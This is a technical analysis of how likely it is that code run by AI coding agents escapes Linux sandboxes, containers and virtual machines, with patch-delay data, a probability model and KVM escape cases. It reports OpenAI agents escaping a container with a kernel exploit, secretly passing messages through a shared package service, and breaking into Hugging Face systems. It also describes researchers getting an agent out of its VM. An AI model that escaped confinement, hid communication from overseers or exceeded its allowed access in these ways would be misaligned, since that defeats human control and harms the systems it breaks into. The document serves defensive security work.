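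The Pixel median comes from only eight combinations of bug and phone. Another nine were still unpatched when the study ended, and half of those had gone at least 154 days without a fix, so including them could raise the median. The study counts a fix as delivered when Google publishes the firmware, not when the owner installs it.

A phone could receive regular updates and still lack a particular fix. The Pixel 10 received three firmware releases and two kernel updates over 76 days, but still lacked a fix that was available elsewhere in Google's kernel. Publicity seemed to speed up delivery somewhat. Fixes for GhostLock and Dirty Frag reached phones a median of 96 days after they entered Google's kernel, compared with 161 days for less famous bugs. Only three of the 17 bugs appeared in Google's Android security bulletins, which may be why some fixes waited for a routine update.

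A Linux laptop doesn't need a manufacturer's firmware to get a new kernel, so its delays should be much shorter than a phone's. The agent's speed at turning a fix into an exploit is more relevant to laptops. If attackers do this routinely, the exposure window starts at the mainline fix. For Copy Fail, the window would have been 48 days instead of 20 on Ubuntu's 6.17 kernel, and 31 days instead of 3 on Debian 11. The interim blocks would also have come too late, because distributions released them only after the disclosure.

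### Live patching and the wait for a restart

Live patching repairs a running kernel. The kernel loads a module containing corrected versions of the faulty functions, then redirects calls from the old versions to the new ones. It switches each process to the new versions when that process isn't in the middle of running the old ones. The user can keep working and restart later.

Live patching works best when a fix changes only a few functions. If a fix changes how the kernel arranges its data, the data already in memory is still in the old form, so a live patch may be difficult or unsafe. Each live patch also has to match the exact kernel it repairs. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:2557* (2026), for example, provides separate packages for five builds of the same kernel version. Vendors have to prepare and test all of these, so they tend to reserve live patches for serious bugs on kernels they support.

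Live patching applies a kernel fix without a restart, but users still have to wait for the vendor to release the patch. It is mainly a service for companies that run servers, although Ubuntu includes it in a subscription that is free for up to five machines. Developers on Fedora or Arch, which get new kernels sooner, generally have to restart to use them.

The delay added by waiting for a restart depends on how often Linux developers restart their machines, which apparently nobody has measured. If a developer restarts every seven days and a fix arrives at a random moment, the average wait is 3.5 days. With a restart every 30 days, it is 15 days.

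Irregular restarts make the average wait longer than half the average gap between restarts, because a fix is more likely to arrive during a long gap than a short one. Suppose half of a developer's gaps last two days and half last 28. Then 28 of every 30 days fall in a long gap, where the average wait is 14 days, so the overall average wait is about 13 days, compared with 7.5 days for half the average gap.

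Some developers have reason to delay a restart, because it closes terminals, editors and running agents, and the new kernel may cause trouble with extra drivers. In its notice of 19 May, Ubuntu warned that users would have to rebuild any third-party kernel modules, although a standard upgrade normally does this automatically. A company that manages its developers' laptops could measure the delay by comparing the kernel each machine is running with the newest one installed on it.

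### Which kernel is the developer running?

The dates for Debian, Red Hat and Ubuntu apply to computers that run those systems directly. Many developers instead run Linux inside Windows or macOS, where someone else supplies the kernel.

| Where the code runs | Who supplies the kernel | What puts a new kernel into use |
|---|---|---|
| Linux laptop, including containers in Docker Engine | The distribution | Installing the package and restarting the computer |
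| Windows Subsystem for Linux, version 2 | Microsoft | Updating the subsystem and restarting it |
| Docker Desktop on macOS or Linux | Docker | Installing a new release of Docker Desktop |
| Docker Desktop on Windows, using the Linux subsystem | Microsoft | Updating the subsystem and restarting it |

Windows Subsystem for Linux lets a developer install Ubuntu or another Linux distribution on a Windows machine. Version 2 runs all the installed distributions in a lightweight virtual machine, on one kernel that Microsoft builds. Ubuntu's updates don't change that kernel, so a developer can install every Ubuntu security update and still run a vulnerable kernel. A new kernel can start only after the virtual machine stops, and closing a terminal window may not stop it. Developers who use a custom kernel instead have to update it themselves.

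The kernel is even less visible in Docker Desktop. Containers need a Linux kernel, so on a Mac the application runs them in a background Linux virtual machine. The kernel comes with the application, so a macOS update doesn't replace it. Neither does a newer container image, which contains programs and libraries but uses whatever kernel is already running. Developers therefore don't get kernel fixes until they update Docker Desktop.

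Docker Engine runs containers on a Linux laptop's own kernel, but Docker Desktop starts a virtual machine even on Linux. Someone who uses Docker Desktop and also runs a coding agent directly on the laptop has two Linux kernels to keep up to date, one from the distribution and one from Docker. On a Mac, an agent that runs outside a container doesn't use a Linux kernel, so Linux exploits matter only for the code it runs in a container.

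## What chance of escape do these figures imply?

In a simple model, the chance that some public exploit could have broken a strict sandbox on a promptly updated machine on a given day in 2026 was roughly 3% to 21%. For a loose sandbox on a machine that gets fixes slowly, the chance was about 51% to 92%. These figures cover only whether an escape was possible, and attempts seem to be far rarer. In one known case, AI agents used a kernel exploit to leave a container, but there is apparently no public report of a coding agent doing so on a developer's laptop.

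### How the model works

The model has three inputs. L is the number of usable public exploits that appear in a year, r is the share of them that a sandboxed process can reach, and w is the average exposure window in days.

Each year, L × r reachable exploits appear, and each stays usable for w days. The average number open on any one day is therefore L × r × w / 365. If the exploits arrive independently of one another, the number open on a particular day follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of random arrivals. The chance that none is open is then exp(−L × r × w / 365), where exp(−x) means 2.718 raised to the power −x. The chance that at least one is open is what remains:

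1 − exp(−L × r × w / 365)

Only the average window matters here, so one window of 60 days and one of no days count the same as two of 30. The average has to include exploits that appear after the machine has the fix, each of which counts as a window of no days.

Three cases with round numbers show how the formula behaves. They are illustrations, not estimates.

| L | r | w | Average number open | Chance that at least one is open |
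|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 30 | 8 × 0.5 × 30 / 365 = 0.33 | 28% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 7 | 8 × 0.5 × 7 / 365 = 0.077 | 7% |
| 30 | 0.5 | 30 | 30 × 0.5 × 30 / 365 = 1.23 | 71% |

When the chance of escape is small, it is almost proportional to each input, so cutting the window from 30 days to seven cuts the chance to about a quarter. At higher values the windows start to overlap, so the chance rises more slowly. The third case has nearly four times as many exploits as the first, but the chance is only two and a half times as high.

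The daily chance of escape is a suitable measure for code that runs once, such as the tests of a package that a developer tries and then deletes. Code that stays on the machine can escape on any later day when a reachable exploit is available. In the first two cases, four reachable exploits appear each year on average, so the chance of a year with none is exp(−4), or about 2%.

### With values from the record

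The counts and measurements so far support an L of about 15 to 30 for 2026, and an r of 0.1 to 0.4 in a strict sandbox and 0.5 to 0.9 in a loose one. The window depends on the distribution and on how often the developer restarts. Debian 11 had a repaired kernel three days after the Copy Fail exploit came out, and restarting weekly adds 3.5 days on average, for a total of about seven days. The repair for Ubuntu's 6.17 kernel took 20 days, and restarting monthly adds an average of 15, for a total of 35.

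| Sandbox | Fixes | Chance with L = 15 | Chance with L = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (r = 0.1 to 0.4) | Quick (w = 7) | 3% to 11% | 6% to 21% |
| Strict (r = 0.1 to 0.4) | Slow (w = 35) | 13% to 44% | 25% to 68% |
| Loose (r = 0.5 to 0.9) | Quick (w = 7) | 13% to 23% | 25% to 40% |
| Loose (r = 0.5 to 0.9) | Slow (w = 35) | 51% to 73% | 76% to 92% |

The lowest figure in the bottom row, for example, comes from 15 × 0.5 × 35 / 365 = 0.72, and 1 − exp(−0.72) is about 51%.

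A loose sandbox that gets fixes quickly is no worse than a strict one that gets them slowly. Developers can't change L, but restarting every week may help them as much as a better filter. The filter still matters a lot on a machine that gets fixes slowly. Codex left five of the 11 well-known bugs reachable with network access off, and all 11 with full network access. With L at 15 and w at 35, turning on full network access raises the chance of escape from 48% to 76%.

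Both values of w come from a single bug, and other bugs had very different windows. A well-kept machine was probably never exposed to CVE-2026-23111, but even a well-kept Ubuntu machine could be exposed to CVE-2026-80521. *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that kernel developers fixed that bug on 6 August and that the security firm DepthFirst published an exploit on 22 September. A day later, Ubuntu still listed the main kernels of its 24.04 and 26.04 releases as vulnerable.

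That bug also shows how much r depends on which exploits happen to turn up. It is a use-after-free in the code that cleans up after local sockets, and ordinary operations in a standard container can reach it. Codex's filter allows local sockets, so it would probably have let this exploit through. Claude Code's optional filter blocks them and might have stopped the exploit, if it covers every way of creating local sockets.

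### What the model leaves out

Some exploits fail. The GhostLock exploit, for example, would seldom work on a kernel with random stack placement. You can allow for this by multiplying L by the average success rate on the machine. The correction is smaller if the attacker can try again. An exploit that works one time in five, and does no harm when it fails, has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. If a failure crashes the machine, the developer may notice something is wrong, though many people would just restart and carry on.

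An exploit may also be written for a different kernel. DepthFirst, for instance, demonstrated its exploit on Ubuntu 26.04. Adapting an exploit to another build used to take skill and patience, which probably kept many attackers out. This obstacle is weaker now that AI agents can adapt exploits, as OpenAI's did in July with CVE-2026-53362.

The assumption that exploits arrive independently is false for 2026. Techzine reports that the flaw behind Copy Fail led to the discovery of Dirty Frag, and several similar bugs followed within weeks. When exploits cluster, their windows overlap more than the model predicts, leaving more of the year with no window open.

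The dates of the public exploits show how large this error is. Adding CVE-2026-80521 to the 15 bugs counted earlier makes 16. If each had stayed open for 30 days and the sandbox had blocked none of them, at least one would have been open every day from 29 April to 26 August and from 22 September to 18 November. That is 178 days, or 53% of the 339 days up to 5 December. The formula gives 76% for the same inputs.

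The chance also varied widely around the average. By this count, it was zero in March and 100% in June. One update can fix several bugs found close together, so a developer who restarted at the end of June ended their exposure to many bugs at once. But someone who restarted in mid-May to fix Copy Fail was exposed to new exploits within days.

Zero-days make escape more likely than L implies, because L counts only public exploits. About two thirds of the 948 bugs that OpenAI's agents exploited in the autumn were not under public discussion. Anyone who can exploit such a bug doesn't need to wait for a public exploit. Fikar reports in *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* that the model OpenAI used found about five times as many root bugs as its July model, even though developers had kept fixing the kernel in between. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model wrote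 Linux root exploits on its own, and that non-experts can use it to find and exploit sophisticated vulnerabilities.

A strict sandbox can still make a private exploit more expensive. OpenAI's exploits cost about $1,280 each on ordinary distributions, but dividing the cost of the whole run by the 21 that worked on kernelCTF's hardened system gives about $58,000 each. The second figure is crude because the run was not aimed at kernelCTF, but it suggests that removing optional kernel features could price out an attacker with a small budget while doing little to stop one with a large one.

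Because of these omissions, the table overstates the chance of escape for attackers who copy public exploits without changing them, and understates it for attackers who can find their own.

### Who has tried?

An escape happens only if code in the sandbox attempts one while a window is open and the exploit works. If, for illustration, one developer in 1,000 runs a package containing a public kernel exploit in a given year, and a window is open half the time, about one in 2,000 would suffer an escape that year. This multiplication somewhat understates the risk, because attackers prefer fresh exploits and so tend to strike while windows are open. Nobody seems to have measured how often packages carry such exploits.

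CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities gives some idea of how often attackers use kernel bugs. In late August 2026 it included more than two dozen Linux kernel bugs, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems* (2026), which is few compared with the thousands of kernel CVEs issued each year. The University of Wisconsin–Madison marks only two of its nine entries for 2026, Copy Fail and Bad Epoll, as actively exploited, but Techzine also reports attacks using Dirty Frag, which the university marks as unexploited.

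An entry on CISA's list means that someone has used the bug in an attack. It doesn't show how many victims there were or whether the attack started inside a sandbox. Many attackers use a kernel bug after breaking into a server some other way. Entries can also come late. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* dates Dirty COW's entry to March 2022, but attackers were using the bug in 2016. CISA only started the list in November 2021, which explains most of that delay.

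CVE-2026-53362 is on the list because OpenAI's agents used it to escape from a container. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the escape to 19 July 2026 and says the container was part of Artifactory, a service that stores software packages. SecurityWeek found no other reports of attacks with this bug when CISA listed it on 27 August. CISA nevertheless recommended patching it within three days, versus two weeks for an Artifactory flaw that the agents had also exploited.

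This is the closest thing on record to a kernel escape by a coding agent, but the circumstances were unusual. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations that summer with reduced safeguards, and the model behind most of the wider incident had been trained for persistence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the main evaluation had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had secretly built. So the agents went outside their limits mostly when they were stuck. A coding agent on a laptop isn't told to hack anything, but it does get stuck, and it may be able to look up an exploit online.

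Security researchers at the firm Accomplish AI also got the agent Claude Cowork out of its Linux virtual machine on a Mac by exploiting CVE-2026-46331, known as pedit COW, according to SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*. Kernel developers had fixed the bug in mid-June, about six weeks before the report, so it was an n-day rather than the zero-day described in the headline. The researchers set out to make the agent escape, so their result is evidence of what is possible.

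There are no recorded escapes from coding agents' sandboxes on developers' machines. A handful might have gone unnoticed, though a large wave of such attacks would probably have come to light by now. Companies watch their servers closely, but few developers keep detailed logs of what happens on a laptop, and a restart can erase the traces of a page cache exploit.

### Sandboxes that failed without a kernel bug

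A sandbox can also fail because its makers or users got the rules wrong. *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes such a case in Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, the tool behind Claude Code's sandbox. Before version 0.0.16, the tool did not properly enforce its network limits if the policy listed no allowed domains. A user who wanted to block the whole internet might have left that list empty, and sandboxed code could then have made requests outside the sandbox. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* records that a user reported the error and Anthropic corrected it.

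INCIBE gives this flaw a severity of 1.8 out of 10, far below the 7.8 for Copy Fail. The score makes sense because the flaw gave nobody root and didn't expose the developer's files. But an attacker could benefit from it without an exploit, using only an ordinary request to a web server. Build tools make such requests all the time, so code probably crossed this boundary unintentionally on many machines. The flaw was also easier to fix, since updating one program doesn't require restarting the computer.

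OpenAI's incident in the summer of 2026 also began with a design mistake. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install packages through Artifactory, which was connected to the internet. On 12 May an agent left a message for other agents in the service's files. Other agents later did the same, and after OpenAI rebuilt the service, they put messages in its folder names. On 26 May, almost eight weeks before any agent used CVE-2026-53362, an agent found a way to make Artifactory send internet requests for it. By the time of the kernel exploit in July, agents had also used exposed passwords and software flaws to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

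Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls this a classic failure to keep systems apart. Each agent was isolated, but all could reach a shared component connected to the network. A perfect kernel would not have prevented that. Coding agents on laptops have similar weak points, such as a proxy outside the sandbox, access to Docker's socket, or a setting that retries failed commands without a sandbox.

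Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and a company's research cluster is very different from a laptop. Still, rule errors are more likely than kernel bugs to cause actual trouble, because a confused agent can cross the boundary by accident when a rule is missing. An attempt to use a kernel bug is unlikely, since the code has to contain an exploit.

### Two views of what the sandbox is for

Some people treat a shared-kernel sandbox as protection against mistakes and opportunistic attacks. On this view, the usual danger is a command that deletes the wrong folder or a package that collects any passwords it can read. Neither involves a kernel exploit, and the sandbox stops both if its file and network rules are right. Anthropic describes the aims of Claude Code's sandbox in roughly these terms, and Ubuntu's developers defend their restriction on user namespaces similarly.

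The triage in Sultan's *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01* (2026) also gives this view some support, since it found no general emergency among July's kernel CVEs. But it is weaker evidence because it dismissed the bug that OpenAI's agents had just used.

Others hold that nobody should rely on such a sandbox against code that can use a public exploit. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own research after the July incident, writing that its models can now find and exploit weaknesses across multiple systems unless there are sufficient safeguards. It is building more isolated sandboxes. Horatau argues that security engineers learned this long ago. Browser makers assume that an attacker will eventually break the sandbox, so they add layers and monitoring to limit the damage.

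Bugcrowd, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, took both views in its advice after Copy Fail. It put sandboxes that run AI-generated code in the highest risk group and recommended moving them to small virtual machines or gVisor. But where a filter already blocked the kernel's cryptographic sockets, it advised patching at the normal pace. The two recommendations differ because the filter reduces r to zero for that bug.

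The two camps have little reason to disagree about L, because it can be counted. They can disagree somewhat about r and w, since a sandbox with a strict filter and weekly restarts is much better than one with neither. They disagree mostly about how likely the confined code is to attempt an escape, which the formula leaves out. If that chance is one in 1,000 a year, even the worst row of the table implies less than one escape per 1,000 developers a year, and better file rules would do more good than a better kernel.

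If the code is certain to try to escape and can keep trying for months, the daily figures no longer apply. Even in the table's best case (L = 15, r = 0.1), an average of 1.5 reachable exploits appear each year, and the chance of at least one in a year is 78%. To get that below 5%, the sandbox would have to block all but about one exploit in 300. The best result on record for any comparable system is Chung's estimate for Android, where about one in 13 might still work. A weekly restart shortens each opportunity but doesn't remove it, because an attacker already on the machine needs only a few seconds.

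The two views also assume different attackers. In the first, the attacker tries public exploits and moves on if they fail. In the second, it is increasingly someone who can adapt an exploit to the machine or use a model to find a new one. With a coding agent, the same model might write the code, run it and decide what to do when it fails, so the chance of an escape attempt depends partly on how the model responds to failure. Developers can't measure this for themselves, and a new version of the model may suddenly change it.

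## Does the record of virtual machines look better?

Public escapes from virtual machines and gVisor are much rarer than root exploits for a shared kernel. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for mid-March to early August 2026 list 14 Linux privilege escalations, counting Dirty Frag as one, and two escapes from KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel. Both escapes needed a feature that a coding agent's virtual machine can usually do without. But fewer people search for escapes than for kernel exploits, and some products run virtual machine software that is more than a year old.

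### What root inside a virtual machine gives an attacker

In a virtual machine, a root exploit takes control of only the guest's kernel. That kernel runs in the processor's kernel mode, but the processor reserves a higher privilege level for the hypervisor. The processor looks up every memory address the guest uses in a table that the hypervisor maintains, and the table contains only the guest's memory. An attacker with root in the guest can therefore rewrite the guest's kernel and page cache but cannot address the host's.

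The attacker needs a second bug to reach the host. KVM runs inside the host's kernel, so a bug there can lead directly to control of the host. Most of the other virtual machine software runs as an ordinary program on the host, such as QEMU or Firecracker, which simulates disks, network cards and other devices. *From Hypervisor to Container* (Baviskar, Sanoj R and Nath, 2026) gives two past examples of such bugs in QEMU, one in its simulation of an old graphics card and one in its simulation of an old network card.

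An attacker who takes over the program that simulates a virtual machine's devices controls only one process on the host, and that process may be in a shared-kernel sandbox. In E2B, Firecracker's seccomp filter allows just 55 system calls, according to Andronchik and Lokhmakov. To take over the host, the attacker would usually need a third bug, in the part of the host's kernel that those calls can reach. Bad Epoll might be one, since a program that simulates devices also has to wait for events.

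gVisor handles system calls in a program called the Sentry. Most Linux exploits fail against it because it doesn't contain the faulty Linux code. An attacker needs a bug in the Sentry itself, and then one in the host's kernel, where the Sentry's own filter allows 84 system calls.

Neither a virtual machine nor a shared-kernel sandbox protects what the developer chooses to share with the confined code. Accomplish AI used pedit COW, a bug in the guest's kernel, when it got Claude Cowork out of its virtual machine. That bug alone should not have been enough to reach the host Mac, so the researchers presumably also used something that the Mac shared with the guest.

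### Januscape

Hyunwoo Kim, who also found Dirty Frag, disclosed Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) on 6 July 2026. The bug is in KVM's support for nested virtualization, which lets a guest run virtual machines of its own. The processor can translate memory addresses for one layer of guests, but for a guest inside a guest, KVM must combine two sets of translation tables into "shadow" tables.

KVM reuses the pages that hold these shadow tables when it can. Before reusing a page, it checked that the page described the right piece of guest memory, but not that it had the right role, which records how KVM is using the page. Reusing a page in the wrong role could leave KVM with a pointer to freed memory (a use-after-free). According to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, the fix is a single line that also compares the roles.

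*Januscape* (Paganini, 2026) dates the KVM bug to August 2010, so the bug lasted almost 16 years, about three times the median lifetime of kernel CVEs. Paganini calls it the first publicly documented KVM escape that works on both Intel and AMD processors.

The attack works only if the host allows nested virtualization and the attacker can run code in the guest's kernel, which normally requires root in the guest. The second condition offers little protection when the guest runs a coding agent. The agent's tests may already run as root, and if they don't, any of the year's Linux root exploits that works on the guest's kernel would give the attacker root.

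In their May tests, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Arrakis ran the confined code as root and gave it working access to KVM inside the guest. The default setup therefore seems to have met both conditions for Januscape six weeks before the disclosure, on any Intel or AMD host without the fix.

Google Cloud considered any virtual machine potentially exposed if it ran on an Intel server that supported nested virtualization, because another customer's guest could take over the shared host. The company patched its hosts while they were running and saw no attacks. People who ran their own hosts had to wait longer:

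- The stable kernels had the fix on 4 July, two days before the disclosure, according to Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026). Talos Linux, the system on which Cozystack's cloud platform runs, had no fixed release on the day of disclosure.
- Ubuntu still listed the fix as pending for every release on 11 July, according to Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*.
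- Amazon Linux received fixes for several of its kernels between 20 and 27 July, two to three weeks after the disclosure, while others were still waiting (AWS's *CVE-2026-53359* (2026)).

In the meantime, administrators could turn off nested virtualization. Few coding projects need it, though people who test virtual machine software inside a virtual machine do.

The code Kim published only crashes the host, according to Arnold, although Cozystack describes it as a working exploit. Kim evidently had a more complete version, because he used the bug to win a prize for escaping from KVM.

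Januscape can also threaten a computer that runs no virtual machines. A local user who can open KVM's device file can create a guest and attack the host from inside it. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* reports that Red Hat Enterprise Linux lets every user write to this file, so Januscape gives any local user root there. By default, Ubuntu lets only root and members of a special group write to it. A shared-kernel sandbox should therefore hide the KVM device file, just as it should block unusual socket types.

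Kim published two more KVM escapes that summer, ITScape for Arm processors in June and Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) in August. Zapscape is another use-after-free in the shadow table code and also requires nested virtualization and control of the guest's kernel. Its published exploit creates a file owned by root on the host, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that an attacker would have to adapt it to work in a real cloud. Distributions received five days' notice of Zapscape through the linux-distros list, but Debian 11, 12 and 13 were still vulnerable on the day of disclosure.

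### Google's reward for escaping from KVM

Google opened kvmCTF, a counterpart to kernelCTF for virtual machines, in June 2024. A researcher books time on a guest that runs alone on a physical server and tries to attack the host through KVM. Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) lists rewards of $250,000 for a full escape, $100,000 for writing to any part of the host's memory, $50,000 for reading any part of it, and $20,000 for crashing the host. Unlike in kernelCTF, the bug must be a zero-day.

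Kim entered Januscape, and Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that Google paid the full reward. Januscape is the only known success in about two and a half years, though there may have been others, since Google doesn't seem to publish a list of winners. Researchers have exploited roughly 130 vulnerabilities in kernelCTF, which is about a year older. Some of the difference is due to the stricter entry rule and the much smaller amount of code covered, since only bugs in KVM qualify.

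Other contests pay similar amounts. At Pwn2Own Berlin in 2026, a researcher earned $200,000 for an exploit of VMware's ESXi hypervisor that reached another customer's virtual machine, according to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026). Another contestant could not get an ESXi exploit working in time, according to the organiser's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026).

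These prizes are several times the $20,000 to $70,000 that contests pay for a Linux root exploit. The difference suggests that escapes are harder to find, but it also reflects the damage an escape could do on a cloud server shared by many customers. An attacker holding a private escape worth $250,000 would probably not use it on one developer's laptop. Once someone publishes the code, attackers can get it for free, and the high price no longer protects the developer.

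### Published vulnerabilities and old versions

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also counted the vulnerabilities published between May 2024 and May 2026 for the engine, the software that does the isolating, in each of the five products. They then checked how up to date each product's engine was kept.

| Engine | Product | Kind of isolation | Published vulnerabilities | Possible escapes | Updates as of May 2026 |
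|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| runc | Daytona | Container | 4 | 4 | Current, through Docker |
| gVisor | gVisor | Separate program handles system calls | 3 | 0 | Current, no delay |
| Firecracker | E2B, self-hosted | Virtual machine | 2 | 2 | Same version for 399 days |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Arrakis | Virtual machine | 2 | 1 | Same version for at least 471 days |
| libkrun | microsandbox | Virtual machine | 0 | 0 | New version every one to three months |

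These small numbers leave out the most important difference, which is that few of the Linux kernel's roughly 3,500 CVEs in the same two years expose the host of a virtual machine. The counts also understate the risk of the virtual machine engines, because a bug in KVM counts as a kernel bug. Firecracker depends on KVM, for example, but its row would not include the KVM bugs Januscape and Zapscape.

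The possible escapes differ a lot in how easy they are to exploit. One of Firecracker's, CVE-2026-5747, could let root in the guest run code on the host, but only if the operator had turned on an optional way of connecting devices and other conditions were met. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) states that no AWS service was affected and thanks Anthropic for reporting the bug. The other, described in AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), could overwrite files on the host and was in the jailer, the companion program meant to contain an attacker who has already escaped the virtual machine.

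CVE-2026-45782, a possible escape from Cloud Hypervisor, was a use-after-free in its simulated disk and affected the default settings. The developers had written a test that feeds random input to this part of the code, but their routine checks only compiled the test and never ran it. A security audit for Qubes OS, an operating system built around virtual machines, found the bug instead.

libkrun's zero may only mean that nobody has looked. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no automated bug search in its public code and no academic study of it. They think undiscovered bugs are more likely than none, and they left libkrun out of their ranking. Searching can change such a record quickly. Baviskar and colleagues describe a tool called V-Shuttle that found 35 unknown vulnerabilities in QEMU and another virtual machine program, VirtualBox.

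A strong design can lose its advantage if a product doesn't adopt fixes promptly, as the last column shows. Cloud Hypervisor's developers issued 12 releases, two of which fixed serious vulnerabilities, while Arrakis stayed on one version. Daytona, which has the weakest isolation of the five, received its engine's fixes through ordinary Docker updates. E2B's default version lacked the fix for CVE-2026-5747 for at least 44 days, though that would have mattered only to operators who used the optional setting. The version E2B runs in its own cloud is not public.

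The engines' developers almost always published a vulnerability and its fix on the same day. They waited to announce each bug until the fix was ready, so we can't infer much from these dates about how quickly they worked. gVisor's developers released fixes for four bugs 165 to 458 days before announcing the bugs. During that time, users who always ran the newest version were safe, but users of older versions had no warning, and attackers could study the published changes.

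### What the vendors say about Copy Fail

Google makes gVisor and sells it as GKE Sandbox, part of its Kubernetes service. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for that service state that Copy Fail affected ordinary clusters but not containers in GKE Sandbox. They state the same about Dirty Frag and Fragnesia. The claim is plausible, because the Sentry handles the confined program's requests for sockets and the file data it reads, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov reach a similar conclusion from gVisor's design. However, Google has a commercial interest in the claim, and neither source describes running the exploit against gVisor.

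The same bulletins also cover a well-configured shared-kernel sandbox, so the two can be compared directly. In Autopilot, the version of the service in which Google manages the machines, containers have a seccomp filter by default. Google published six bulletins on kernel root bugs from late April to mid-May 2026. It lists GKE Sandbox as unaffected by all six bugs and Autopilot's default setup as protected against all but one, Copy Fail. Some of that protection came from the filter and some from Google's own operating system, which leaves out certain faulty code. One failure in six is within the 10% to 40% range estimated earlier for a strict agent sandbox. Google still advises customers not to rely on containers as a security boundary, because breakouts are "very common".

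gVisor also has limits. In June 2026, Google disclosed several flaws in containerd, the program that manages containers on its servers. containerd processes some container settings on the host before it starts gVisor, so gVisor cannot contain an attack at that stage. The attacker would need permission to create containers, which code already inside a sandbox normally lacks.

There seems to be no equally clear statement about Firecracker. AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026) lists the services that needed patches but doesn't mention Firecracker. The list includes Fargate, which runs customers' containers, and omits Lambda, which runs short pieces of customers' code. Neither fact shows whether the hosts were at risk, because a service may need a new kernel for its guests even if its hosts are safe, and AWS doesn't explain why any service is missing. Under Firecracker's design,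 Copy Fail should have given an attacker control of only the guest.

### How much of the difference is real?

Much of the difference in record comes from the design of virtual machines. An attacker inside one has to find a bug in a much smaller amount of code, and often has to gain root in the guest first.

The formula from the last section gives a rough comparison. Two escapes for KVM on Intel and AMD machines, Januscape and Zapscape, became public in 2026. If a host allows nested virtualization and gets each fix after 35 days, the chance that at least one escape is open on a given day is 1 − exp(−2 × 35 / 365), or about 17%. That is probably too high, since Januscape's public code only crashes the host. For shared kernels, with 15 exploits a year, the figures were 13% to 44% for a strict sandbox and 51% to 73% for a loose one. Neither escape works with nested virtualization off, so the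 known public risk from KVM on such a machine is close to zero.

Few people have searched for virtual machine escapes, and a count this close to zero depends heavily on how many do. Kim alone published three KVM escapes in three months, after Januscape had gone unnoticed for almost 16 years. Another researcher with the same interest could double the year's total. Anthropic's report to AWS suggests that AI companies have also begun to examine virtual machine software, and the number of known escapes may rise as the number of known kernel bugs did.

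The two records also come from different users. Much of the evidence on virtual machines concerns cloud companies, which can patch thousands of hosts without restarting them and monitor them for attacks. A developer who runs KVM on a Linux laptop gets host fixes through the same slow updates as everyone else. On Windows and macOS, virtual machines normally use Microsoft's or Apple's hypervisor, so neither Januscape nor any reassurance from KVM's record applies to them.
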